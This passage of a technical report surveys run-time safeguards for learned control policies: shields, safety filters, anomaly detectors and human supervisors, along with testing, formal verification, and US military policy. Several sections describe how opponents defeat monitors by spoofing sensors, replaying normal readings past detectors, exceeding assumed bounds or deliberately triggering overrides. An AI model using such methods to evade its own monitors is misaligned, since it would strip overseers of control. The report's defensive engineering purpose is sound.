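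US Air Force F-16s have carried such a safeguard, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* explains that the system uses navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital terrain map to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It waits until the last moment because Air Combat Command wants it to activate only when necessary. Pilots can override it.

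Flying into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 deaths, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the collision-avoidance system can prevent 98 per cent of these deaths. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that in December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s.

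Auto GCAS protects human pilots, but the design also suits learned policies because the proof does not depend on what proposes the action. Even if the policy contains a backdoor or faces an opponent trained to defeat it, the aircraft won't hit the ground as long as the monitor and the backup controller work. Engineers can also retrain the policy without verifying the safeguard again.

### Shields

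A *shield* blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state in a formal model of the task. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) traces the idea to *safety games*, in which one player tries to avoid the forbidden states and the other tries to force play into them. An algorithm works backwards from those states:

1. Mark every forbidden state as lost.
2. If it is the opponent's turn, mark the state as lost if any of its moves leads to a lost state.
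3. If it is the agent's turn, mark the state as lost if all of its moves lead to lost states.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more states qualify.

From any unmarked state, the agent has at least one action that keeps it out of the lost states, and the shield blocks any action that doesn't. Because one bad reply from the opponent is enough to mark a state in step 2, the shield protects against the opponent's worst move in the model.

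*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a shield in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without being caught by an adversary. With the shield, the agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the adversary. When chance is involved, as on a slippery path beside lava, a shield can block actions whose risk exceeds a limit, such as 0.1 per cent. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends shields to robust MDPs, in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie within a set. The agent must always have a way to continue safely, whichever probabilities in that set are correct.

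The main practical obstacle to computing a shield is the number of states. In *Shielded Analysis*, Hsain and Almuhammadi (2026) computed a shield for a network of five machines, each in one of five conditions, such as clean, compromised or isolated. The model had 150,000 states. Each extra machine multiplies that number by five, so a similar model of the 13-machine CAGE 2 network would have about 59 billion. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) reduces the work by dividing a problem into smaller linked models and computing their shields in parallel.

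### Limiting how fast a margin can shrink

Vehicles move through a continuous range of positions and speeds, so engineers often use a *control barrier function* instead of a list of states. This is a number $h$ that measures the safety margin. It is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. If $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, every action must satisfy

$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h$$

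The constant $\alpha$ sets how quickly the system may use up its margin. Suppose $h$ is an aircraft's height above a floor and $\alpha$ is 0.1 per second. At 300 metres, the aircraft may descend at up to $0.1 \times 300 = 30$ metres per second. At 50 metres the limit is 5 metres per second, and at the floor it is zero. An aircraft that always descends as fast as the rule allows takes about 18 seconds to get from 300 metres to 50, and it never reaches the floor.

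A *safety filter* applies the rule by choosing the permitted action closest to the one the policy proposed. If the policy proposes a descent of 20 metres per second, the filter allows it at an altitude of 300 metres but reduces it to 5 metres per second at 50 metres.

The aircraft must be physically able to stay within the limit. At 300 metres with $\alpha = 0.1$, an aircraft descending at the limit has to slow its descent by $\alpha^2 h = 3$ metres per second every second, which is easy. With $\alpha = 1$, it would have to slow by 300 metres per second every second, about 30 times the acceleration due to gravity. Designers therefore have to choose $h$ and $\alpha$ to suit the vehicle.

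### What if the sensors are wrong?

Shields and safety filters both guarantee that a system that starts in the safe set will stay there whatever the policy does. The guarantee assumes that the monitor has access to the true state, disturbances stay within set bounds, and a safe backup action is always available. Hobbs and colleagues warn that it is invalid if the real system differs significantly from the model.

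Sensors are an obvious target because the monitor often uses the same ones as the policy. If an attacker makes the altimeter read 300 metres when the aircraft is at 50, the filter will permit a descent of 30 metres per second, and the aircraft can reach the floor in less than two seconds. According to *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), most research on run-time safeguards has assumed that nobody is manipulating the sensors.

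Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, showed this weakness on a real four-rotor drone that had to stay inside a 6-by-6-metre square. They falsified one position reading in four ways. An ordinary safety filter withstood random noise, but it let the drone leave the square when they fixed the reading at a constant value, shrank it to a quarter of its true value or shifted it by 1.5 metres.

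The replacement filter assumes that an attacker may control any one of eight position and velocity readings, two of each kind. It leaves out each reading in turn and uses the rest, along with recent commands, to work out where the drone could be. It then looks for a command that is safe for every plausible position. If none exists, the drone stops. This filter brought the drone back inside the square and kept it there.

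The test was easier than a real attack. The second set of readings was a copy of the first, which the researchers altered in software, so the experiment did not show how well two independent sets of sensors would agree. A physical attack could also corrupt both sets at once. Two satellite receivers on the same drone, for example, would both pick up a strong false signal.

Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, proves that if an attacker can falsify $q$ measurements, the monitor must be able to work out the safety margin after losing any $2q$ of them. The number doubles because the monitor doesn't know which measurements are false. If one altimeter reads 300 metres and another reads 50, either could be wrong, but a third altimeter can show which one.

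This proof assumes measurements without noise. With noise, some redundancy is still necessary, but the monitor can only make an accident improbable.

Sensors that the attacker cannot influence help a great deal. Al-Eryani studied a model of a mobile phone network in which attackers could falsify measurements from handsets but not counters inside the base stations. With three such counters, the monitor could tolerate six false measurements instead of two. Placement also mattered, and in one comparison two counters at neighbouring cells gave more protection than two placed as far apart as possible.

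A monitor without enough redundancy can still choose actions that are safe in every state consistent with its readings. With altimeters reading 300 and 50 metres, it would limit the descent to 5 metres per second, which is safe if either is correct. But an attacker can then slow the descent at will, or stop it by making one altimeter read zero. Al-Eryani finds the same problem in the phone network. The monitor can prevent an unsafe state, but an attacker who pushes the system far enough can force a switch to the backup controller.

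### Breaking the bounds and using up the fallback

Designers can allow for disturbances by tightening the rule. Suppose the aircraft in the example may meet air that sinks at up to 5 metres per second. The filter subtracts 5 from the permitted descent rate, so at the floor it makes the aircraft climb at 5 metres per second relative to the air. This is enough if the estimate is right, but if the air sinks at 8 metres per second, the aircraft goes through the floor at 3.

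An opponent has a reason to find conditions outside the bounds a safeguard assumes. A filter that keeps a drone away from other aircraft must assume a maximum speed for them, which a faster interceptor can exceed. Hsain and Almuhammadi's shield assumes that an attacker can take only a limited number of machines offline. Its guarantee does not cover an attacker who can take more offline or who uses a technique missing from the model.

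Wider bounds make the safeguard more restrictive. If designers allow for sinking air of 10 metres per second instead of 5, the filter keeps the aircraft above 100 metres even in calm air. Robust MDPs involve the same compromise.

The backup action may also fail against an opponent. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that ground vehicles and hovering aircraft can stop, while fixed-wing aircraft can fly in a circle. These are good ways to avoid accidents, but a drone that hovers or circles over a battlefield is easy to hit. Hovering also requires sensors that show whether the drone is drifting, and the attacker may have corrupted those too. On a computer network, the backup action might be to disconnect machines, which could be what the attacker wants.

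### Setting off the override on purpose

An opponent who knows when a safeguard takes over can try to trigger it. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and calculates their distance from how long each reply takes. If a collision seems likely, TCAS tells the pilots to climb or descend, and they must obey immediately, even if an air traffic controller has told them otherwise. TCAS can't verify who sent a reply, so an attacker could try to trigger these instructions by sending false ones.

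On 1 March 2025, TCAS warned several crews approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport about an aircraft that they could not see and that did not appear on radar. TCAS issued ten orders to manoeuvre and crews abandoned three landings, according to a congressional committee's letter cited by Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026) in *Unknown Target*. The committee wrote that the US aviation regulator attributed the interference to counter-drone equipment that the Secret Service had deployed near the approach path.

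Longo and colleagues think a transmitter on the ground imitated an aircraft and replied too early, which made the false aircraft seem closer. They reproduced the effect in a shielded enclosure and reduced the apparent distance by 1.9 kilometres. They say the incident is consistent with a deliberate attack, but their evidence does not show whether anyone meant to set off the alarms. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, acknowledges in an advisory that false signals can manipulate TCAS. According to Longo and colleagues, the agency considers this unlikely outside a laboratory.

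One response is to find the transmitter sending the false signals. Aircraft automatically broadcast details of each TCAS order, and Longo and colleagues used these to estimate the transmitter's location. In simulations of the most plausible attack, their median error was 855 metres. This could help the authorities stop an attack, but only after some crews had obeyed false orders.

Auto GCAS is harder to trigger by radio because it compares the aircraft's position with a map stored on board. But its response is predictable, so an enemy could chase an aircraft towards the ground, knowing that it will eventually roll level and pull up. A pilot can override the system if the enemy is the greater danger. Designers of a safeguard for a learned policy have to decide whether to allow such exceptions, and the guarantee no longer holds if the policy can switch the safeguard off.

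### Why a crash is easier to rule out than a defeat

Ground-collision avoidance suits this approach because the ground does not react, height is a natural measure of the margin, and pulling up is usually the right response. Dogfighting has no similarly simple margin, and no backup manoeuvre works against every opponent. Computing a shield for Go would require knowing which positions are lost, and therefore solving the game.

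In network defence, a shield can enforce a safety rule without keeping most machines clean. Hsain and Almuhammadi required that an attacker never compromise or disable both the database and its backup server, and that at least three of the five machines keep working. They tested five versions of the network model, and in every one a defender could keep this rule against any attacker the model allowed. They then trained attackers and defenders against each other within the limits of the shield. In one version, an average of 80.7 per cent of machines stayed clean. In another, with different connections, only 22.7 per cent did, although the defender still kept the rule.

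A stricter rule would prevent more harm, but perhaps no defender could always keep it. The model also assumes that both sides know the condition of every machine. Real defenders, like those in the CAGE simulators, have only incomplete alerts, so they may not know which actions the shield should block.

### Detecting unfamiliar situations

A detector can look for dangers without a complete list of them. It scores how unfamiliar each observation is, perhaps based on its distance from the training data or on how much several networks disagree about it. If the score passes a threshold, the system switches to a backup controller or alerts a person.

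Even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. A detector that checks ten observations a second and wrongly flags one in 10,000 will raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. If an attack occurs once in 1,000 hours, the detector will raise about 3,600 false alarms for each real attack. Raising the detector's threshold reduces false alarms but can delay the response, leaving the backup controller less room to recover.

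Responding to a false alarm can also cause harm. In the *RoAd-RL* tests, one detector did more damage than the basic attack.

A detector of unfamiliar situations may flag harmless ones, such as the random opponents that the simulated sumo wrestlers faced. It is also unlikely to flag familiar situations that are dangerous, such as the ordinary postures from which DeepMind's humanoid sometimes fell.

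An adaptive attacker can train against the detector to find an attack that stays below its threshold. It can also record normal sensor readings and replay them later. Tan and colleagues note that such a *replay attack* can defeat a detector that monitors each sensor separately, because the replayed readings are normal. Comparing sensors is more effective. For example, an altimeter that keeps reporting the same height after the aircraft has been ordered to descend shows that something is wrong.

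Al-Eryani describes an earlier detector for falsified phone-network data that caught between 62 and 99 per cent of attacks, depending on how much the attacker exaggerated the values. But if a detector has too few trustworthy measurements, a safe state and an unsafe one can give it identical readings, and no amount of training data will let it tell them apart.

### Handing control to a person

A human supervisor may notice a problem that no designer foresaw, but has to act in time. Hobbs and colleagues describe a training flight over Arizona in May 2016 on which a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, an average of more than 900 feet (about 275 metres) per second.

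The instructor, who was watching from another aircraft, ordered the student to recover as the F-16 passed 12,500 feet, then again at 11,000 and 9,000. Automatic warnings also sounded in the cockpit. At about the time of the third call, Auto GCAS took over and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had recognized the danger but could not fly the student's aircraft. The student began to help only after waking up, when Auto GCAS had already started the recovery.

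Someone supervising a learned policy may face a similar problem. At that rate of descent, spending two seconds working out what is wrong would mean losing more than half a kilometre of height. Frequent false alarms make a quick response less likely, since people may learn to ignore them. A person has a better chance of intervening in time when the danger develops slowly or when the system can wait for approval, for example before a network defender restores a server.

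A remote supervisor, unlike the safety pilots on board the X-62A, depends on a radio link that an opponent can jam. Designers must decide in advance whether an uncrewed aircraft should continue, return or land when the link fails. An opponent who learns which it will do can use jamming as another way to trigger the override.

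## What can testing and verification prove before deployment?

A run-time safeguard covers only the dangers its designers could define in advance. For the rest, developers have to decide before deployment whether the policy itself is good enough. They can measure its average failure rate with ordinary tests and look for weaknesses by attacking it. Mathematical proofs can cover every case, but only within a model of the environment.

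### What a clean record shows

Suppose a policy fails with an unknown probability $p$ in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 trials without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent. To be equally confident that it is below one in a million, they need three million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million if one trial fails.

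The calculation applies to one version of the policy, so a retrained policy needs new trials. It also requires the trials to be independent. If a developer runs 3,000 trials on 30 simulated landscapes, and the landscape alone determines whether the policy fails, there are in effect only 30 trials and the bound is about 10 per cent.

The test conditions must also come up as often as they will in use. If condition $c$ makes up a share $q(c)$ of the trials, and the policy fails in it with probability $f(c)$, then the tests put a limit on the average

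$$p = \sum_c q(c)\,f(c)$$

An opponent who chooses the conditions will pick the one with the highest $f(c)$, so the bound on the average no longer applies. Suppose a policy always fails against one manoeuvre, which comes up in one trial in 10,000. A run of 3,000 random trials has a 74 per cent chance of missing it. The bound of 0.1 per cent on the average is still correct, but an opponent who knows the manoeuvre can make the policy fail every time. KataGo had done well in years of ordinary play before an adversary beat it in almost every game.

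### Choosing tests that are likely to fail

Testers can find more failures by choosing which trials to run. They can start with the hardest tasks, but *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) warns that these may not be enough and recommends spreading tests evenly when nobody knows where the failures are. For example, a tester who tried the net-carrying drone only against targets trained to evade it would not have learned that it usually missed hovering targets in a large arena.

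Another approach is to predict where failures will occur. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) describes a network that estimates the probability of failure from each starting state. Each test result improves the estimates, which then guide the next test. Because this method concentrates on risky conditions, testers have to weight the results by how common each condition is in normal use, or they will overestimate the failure rate.

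*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to find the likeliest path to a failure. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how Lee and colleagues applied it to a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, looking for the most probable flight paths that ended in a mid-air collision. The method trains an adversary in a simulator:

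1. At each step $t$, the adversary chooses a disturbance $x_t$, such as a sensor error or a turn by the other aircraft.
2. The simulator works out how the system under test responds and reports whether it has failed.
3. The adversary gains reward for causing a failure and loses reward for using improbable disturbances.

Designers often add $\log p(x_t)$, the log-probability of the disturbance, to the adversary's reward at each step. If the disturbances are independent, these terms add up to the log-probability of the whole path, so the adversary earns more reward for more probable failures. Suppose one collision requires a single sensor error with a probability of one in a million, and another requires three turns that each have a probability of 5 per cent. The second path has a probability of 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. It is 125 times as likely as the first, so engineers should probably fix it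 first.

These probabilities describe ordinary operation, but an enemy pilot would use the one-in-a-million path if they could cause it. To test against an opponent, testers can therefore drop the penalty for improbable disturbances and limit the adversary only to what the opponent could physically do. The method then becomes a search for an adversarial policy.

### Attacking a policy to test it

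Testing can prove that a policy has a weakness by finding a successful attack, but finding none may only mean that the search was poor. When Potteiger and colleagues trained attackers against the network defender KEEP, four training runs with the attacker's original abilities produced no successful attack. Even if those runs count as four independent trials, the chance that another run succeeds could be as high as 53 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. That bound applies only to attackers trained in the same way, and training with a better reward made attacks on the other defender, CardiffUni, far more damaging.

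A test report should therefore describe the attacker as carefully as it describes the policy. It should state:

- what access the attacker had, for example whether it could read the policy's parameters, query a private copy or only meet the policy in play, and how often
- how much computing power it used, in total and compared with the policy's own training, and how many training runs failed
- how freely it could adapt, including whether it trained again after the developers had finished their defence and whether it could start afresh with a different strategy.

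The original adversary won no games against the first repaired version of KataGo, but it won most of them after a little more training. A report that gave only the first result would have been accurate but badly misleading. A report also needs to define the score exactly, because a hidden penalty distorted comparisons in CAGE 4.

### Proving what a controller will do

*Formal verification* proves a property for every case in a mathematical model instead of testing a sample of cases. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) distinguishes two kinds. *Open-loop verification* checks a network's outputs for a range of inputs. For example, the certificates for Atari agents show that no small change to the image could alter an action. *Closed-loop verification* checks a network that controls a system over time, so each action affects the next input.

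A closed-loop verifier computes a set that contains every state the system could reach:

1. It starts with a box that contains all the permitted starting states.
2. It calculates limits on the network's actions for every state in the box.
3. It uses a model of the system to find a new box that contains every possible next state.
4. It repeats this for each step until the end of the period.
5. If no box overlaps the unsafe states, the controller is safe in the model.

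The boxes are usually larger than necessary. Suppose the state $x$ is between 0.9 and 1.1, the controller's action is $u = -0.5x$, and the next state is $x + u$. The true range of the next state is 0.45 to 0.55. If a verifier treats $u$ as independent of $x$ and combines their separate ranges, it gets 0.35 to 0.65, which is three times as wide. This ratio triples at every step, so after ten steps the calculated range is about 59,000 times as wide as the true one. A box that overlaps the unsafe states may therefore be a false alarm. The verifier can split the box into smaller ones and try again, or track how the quantities depend on each other, but both take more computation.

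Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, combined these remedies in a tool called CLIPPER. They tested it on 12 standard problems and compared it with five other tools. In four problems, sampled trajectories indicated that the controller did not meet its requirement. CLIPPER proved that the controller met its requirement in six of the other eight, using one workstation with a consumer graphics card.

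| Problem | Variables in the state | Units in the network's hidden layers | Steps covered | Time CLIPPER took to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 seconds |
| Stabilizing a cart | 4 | 300 | 20 | 0.7 seconds |
| Controlling a rigid body's orientation | 6 | 192 | 30 | 3.5 seconds |
| Driving a simple car to a goal | 4 | 500 | 50 | 79 seconds |
| Avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 865 seconds |
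| Avoiding an obstacle, adversarial training | 4 | 128 | 30 | 106 seconds |
| Stabilizing a quadrotor's altitude | 12 | 192 | 50 | Not proved by any tool |
| Docking a spacecraft | 4 | 512 | 40 | Not proved by any tool |

The feasible problems therefore have a handful of state variables, a few hundred units and a few dozen steps. Size alone does not decide whether a proof succeeds. The docking problem has only four variables and simple linear motion, while CLIPPER computed the reachable states of an aircraft with 12 variables over 20 steps in 15 seconds. Adversarial training made verification about eight times faster in the obstacle problem, perhaps because small changes in the controller's input then changed its output less.

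For the quadrotor, 50 steps last only five seconds. Networks that play Go or steer by camera are also far larger than these controllers. Akinwande and colleagues did apply CLIPPER to a camera-based emergency braking system, in experiments that took 120 hours on a data-centre processor. A second network generates the camera images from the car's distance to an obstacle, so any proof covers only images that this network can generate. Those may not include an obstacle that someone has painted to deceive the camera.

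Every proof depends on its model of the environment. In the cruise-control problem, the car in front receives one fixed braking command, and the model includes no disturbances. The proof shows that the following car keeps a safe distance at every tenth of a second for five seconds, but gives no guarantee if the car in front brakes harder.

A verifier can replace the fixed command with a range, so that the boxes cover every way the driver could brake within it. The proof then holds against the worst driver in that range, without anyone having to find that driver's strategy. Random tests and failed attacks can't establish this guarantee. But a wider range produces larger boxes, which makes the proof harder, and an opponent may still act outside the range.

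### Analysing how a policy could cause harm

Testers and verifiers both need to know which outcomes are unsafe and which conditions to include. Engineers can work this out using *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA). They diagram who or what controls each part of a system and what feedback each controller receives. They then consider four ways a command could be unsafe: the controller doesn't give it when needed, gives it in the wrong context, gives it too early or too late, or stops it too soon. The fixed-wing interceptor that chased a bird, for example, gave a pursuit command in the wrong context.

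*Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) adapts STPA to learned policies, with funding from the US Army. An ordinary control system has separate parts that engineers can diagram, but a learned policy turns observations into actions in a single network. The researchers therefore divide the policy's task into subtasks by hand and analyse the actions in each. They then disturb the policy's sensors, actions and surroundings, or delay its inputs, to see which unsafe actions occur and how often.

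They demonstrated the process on a drone that had to keep a minimum distance from obstacles. It succeeded in 100 per cent of trials in the original conditions, 90 per cent with a new type of obstacle and 55 per cent in heavy wind. Adding wind to the training raised the success rate in heavy wind to 95 per cent. The researchers' presentation does not give the number of trials. The rounded percentages would fit 20 trials in each condition, in which case even the 100 per cent result would be compatible with a failure rate of 14 per cent.

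This kind of analysis can also produce limits on use, such as a maximum wind speed. Its results depend on which subtasks and disturbances the engineers think of, and Senczyszyn and colleagues list automatic ways of choosing both as future work. The demonstration included no opponent. Engineers could add one to the diagram as another controller and consider which of the drone's commands it might provoke, but they would still have to search for the actions that provoke those commands.

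### Putting the evidence together in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated operating environment. It divides a main claim into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. For a drone interceptor, the main claim might be that it will not hit a crewed aircraft while flying over a certain test range in winds below 10 metres per second. A proof about the run-time safeguard could support one part of the argument, and flight tests could support the assumption that the safeguard's sensors are accurate in those winds.

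Writing the argument down exposes gaps, such as a proof that depends on accurate position data when nobody has tested the receiver against spoofing. It also links each assumption to the claims that depend on it. If an opponent captures a drone, for example, the operators know to reconsider the claims that depend on no opponent having a copy of the policy.

A safety case can be no stronger than its evidence. For large networks, nobody has the evidence needed to claim that no opponent can defeat the policy. A narrower claim about named attackers, with stated access and resources, can be supported. Whoever writes the safety case also has an interest in the system's approval, so an independent reviewer should look for flaws in the argument.

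### Military rules in late 2026

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, first issued in 2012. The 2023 version requires realistic tests to ensure that such weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt. The directive does not ban any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Certain weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before troops can use them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive either review when the military need is urgent, according to SOFREP.

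The directive contains no specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so it does not define how hard testers must search for an attack. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so outsiders can't easily find out how officials apply the directive.

A separate guidebook from the department's developmental test office recommends practices for testing AI. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the guidebook states that traditional test designs may not work and that testing has to continue after fielding. The technology chief of the autopilot maker UAV Navigation-Grupo Oesía told the magazine that evaluations now include jamming and spoofing, and that defence personnel increasingly observe or run these evaluations.

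The White House's *NATIONAL SECURITY PRESIDENTIAL MEMORANDUM/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed in early September, and there appear to be no public reports of a revised text as of early December. The department may have issued one without announcing it, as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports it did with its targeting doctrine in April. The new doctrine describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, although a Pentagon official said that a human always remains involved in critical decisions. People who only monitor a system have less chance to catch its mistakes, which makes testing before deployment more important.

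The offices responsible for this work are small. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports findings from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The division that teaches the Defense Department's guidelines on responsible AI had permission to hire ten people in 2023, but only three of those positions were filled in February 2026. The GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor their system after deployment.

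International rules do not yet fill the gap. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* reports that countries in UN talks agreed on the basic elements of a definition of lethal autonomous weapons only in September 2026.

### Speed and rigour

The Pentagon is trying to approve counter-drone weapons faster, whether or not they use AI. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarizes a memo of 28 September 2026 on these weapons. Under the memo, commanders must weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using a system. Officials must accept relevant test results from other services, and they can give interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the department issued a corrected copy in November.

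A good argument for counting delay as a risk is that troops without a defence against drones may die while they wait for one. Sharing test results also avoids duplicate work. But a result from one place supports a claim about another only if the conditions are similar, and opponents in the two places may use different tactics. The memo lets a service repeat a safety review if a material change creates new risk. For a learned policy, a new enemy tactic can create such a risk even if the system hasn't changed.

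The department also wants to rely more on results from the field. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which autonomous systems it buys in large numbers. Combat involves real opponents, which most published tests lack. However, it exposes weaknesses only after they have done harm, and a system may succeed at first because opponents have not yet had time to study it.

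Some rigorous tests can be run quickly. DeepMind's adversary took about an hour and a quarter, including its own training, to find a case in which the simulated humanoid fell, so developers could run a similar search after every update. Harder targets take much more computing. The further training used to beat the transformer-based Go program took 409 GPU-days. To fit that into the 48 hours that West and colleagues allow for an update, a test office would need about 200 GPUs and a way to divide the work efficiently among them.
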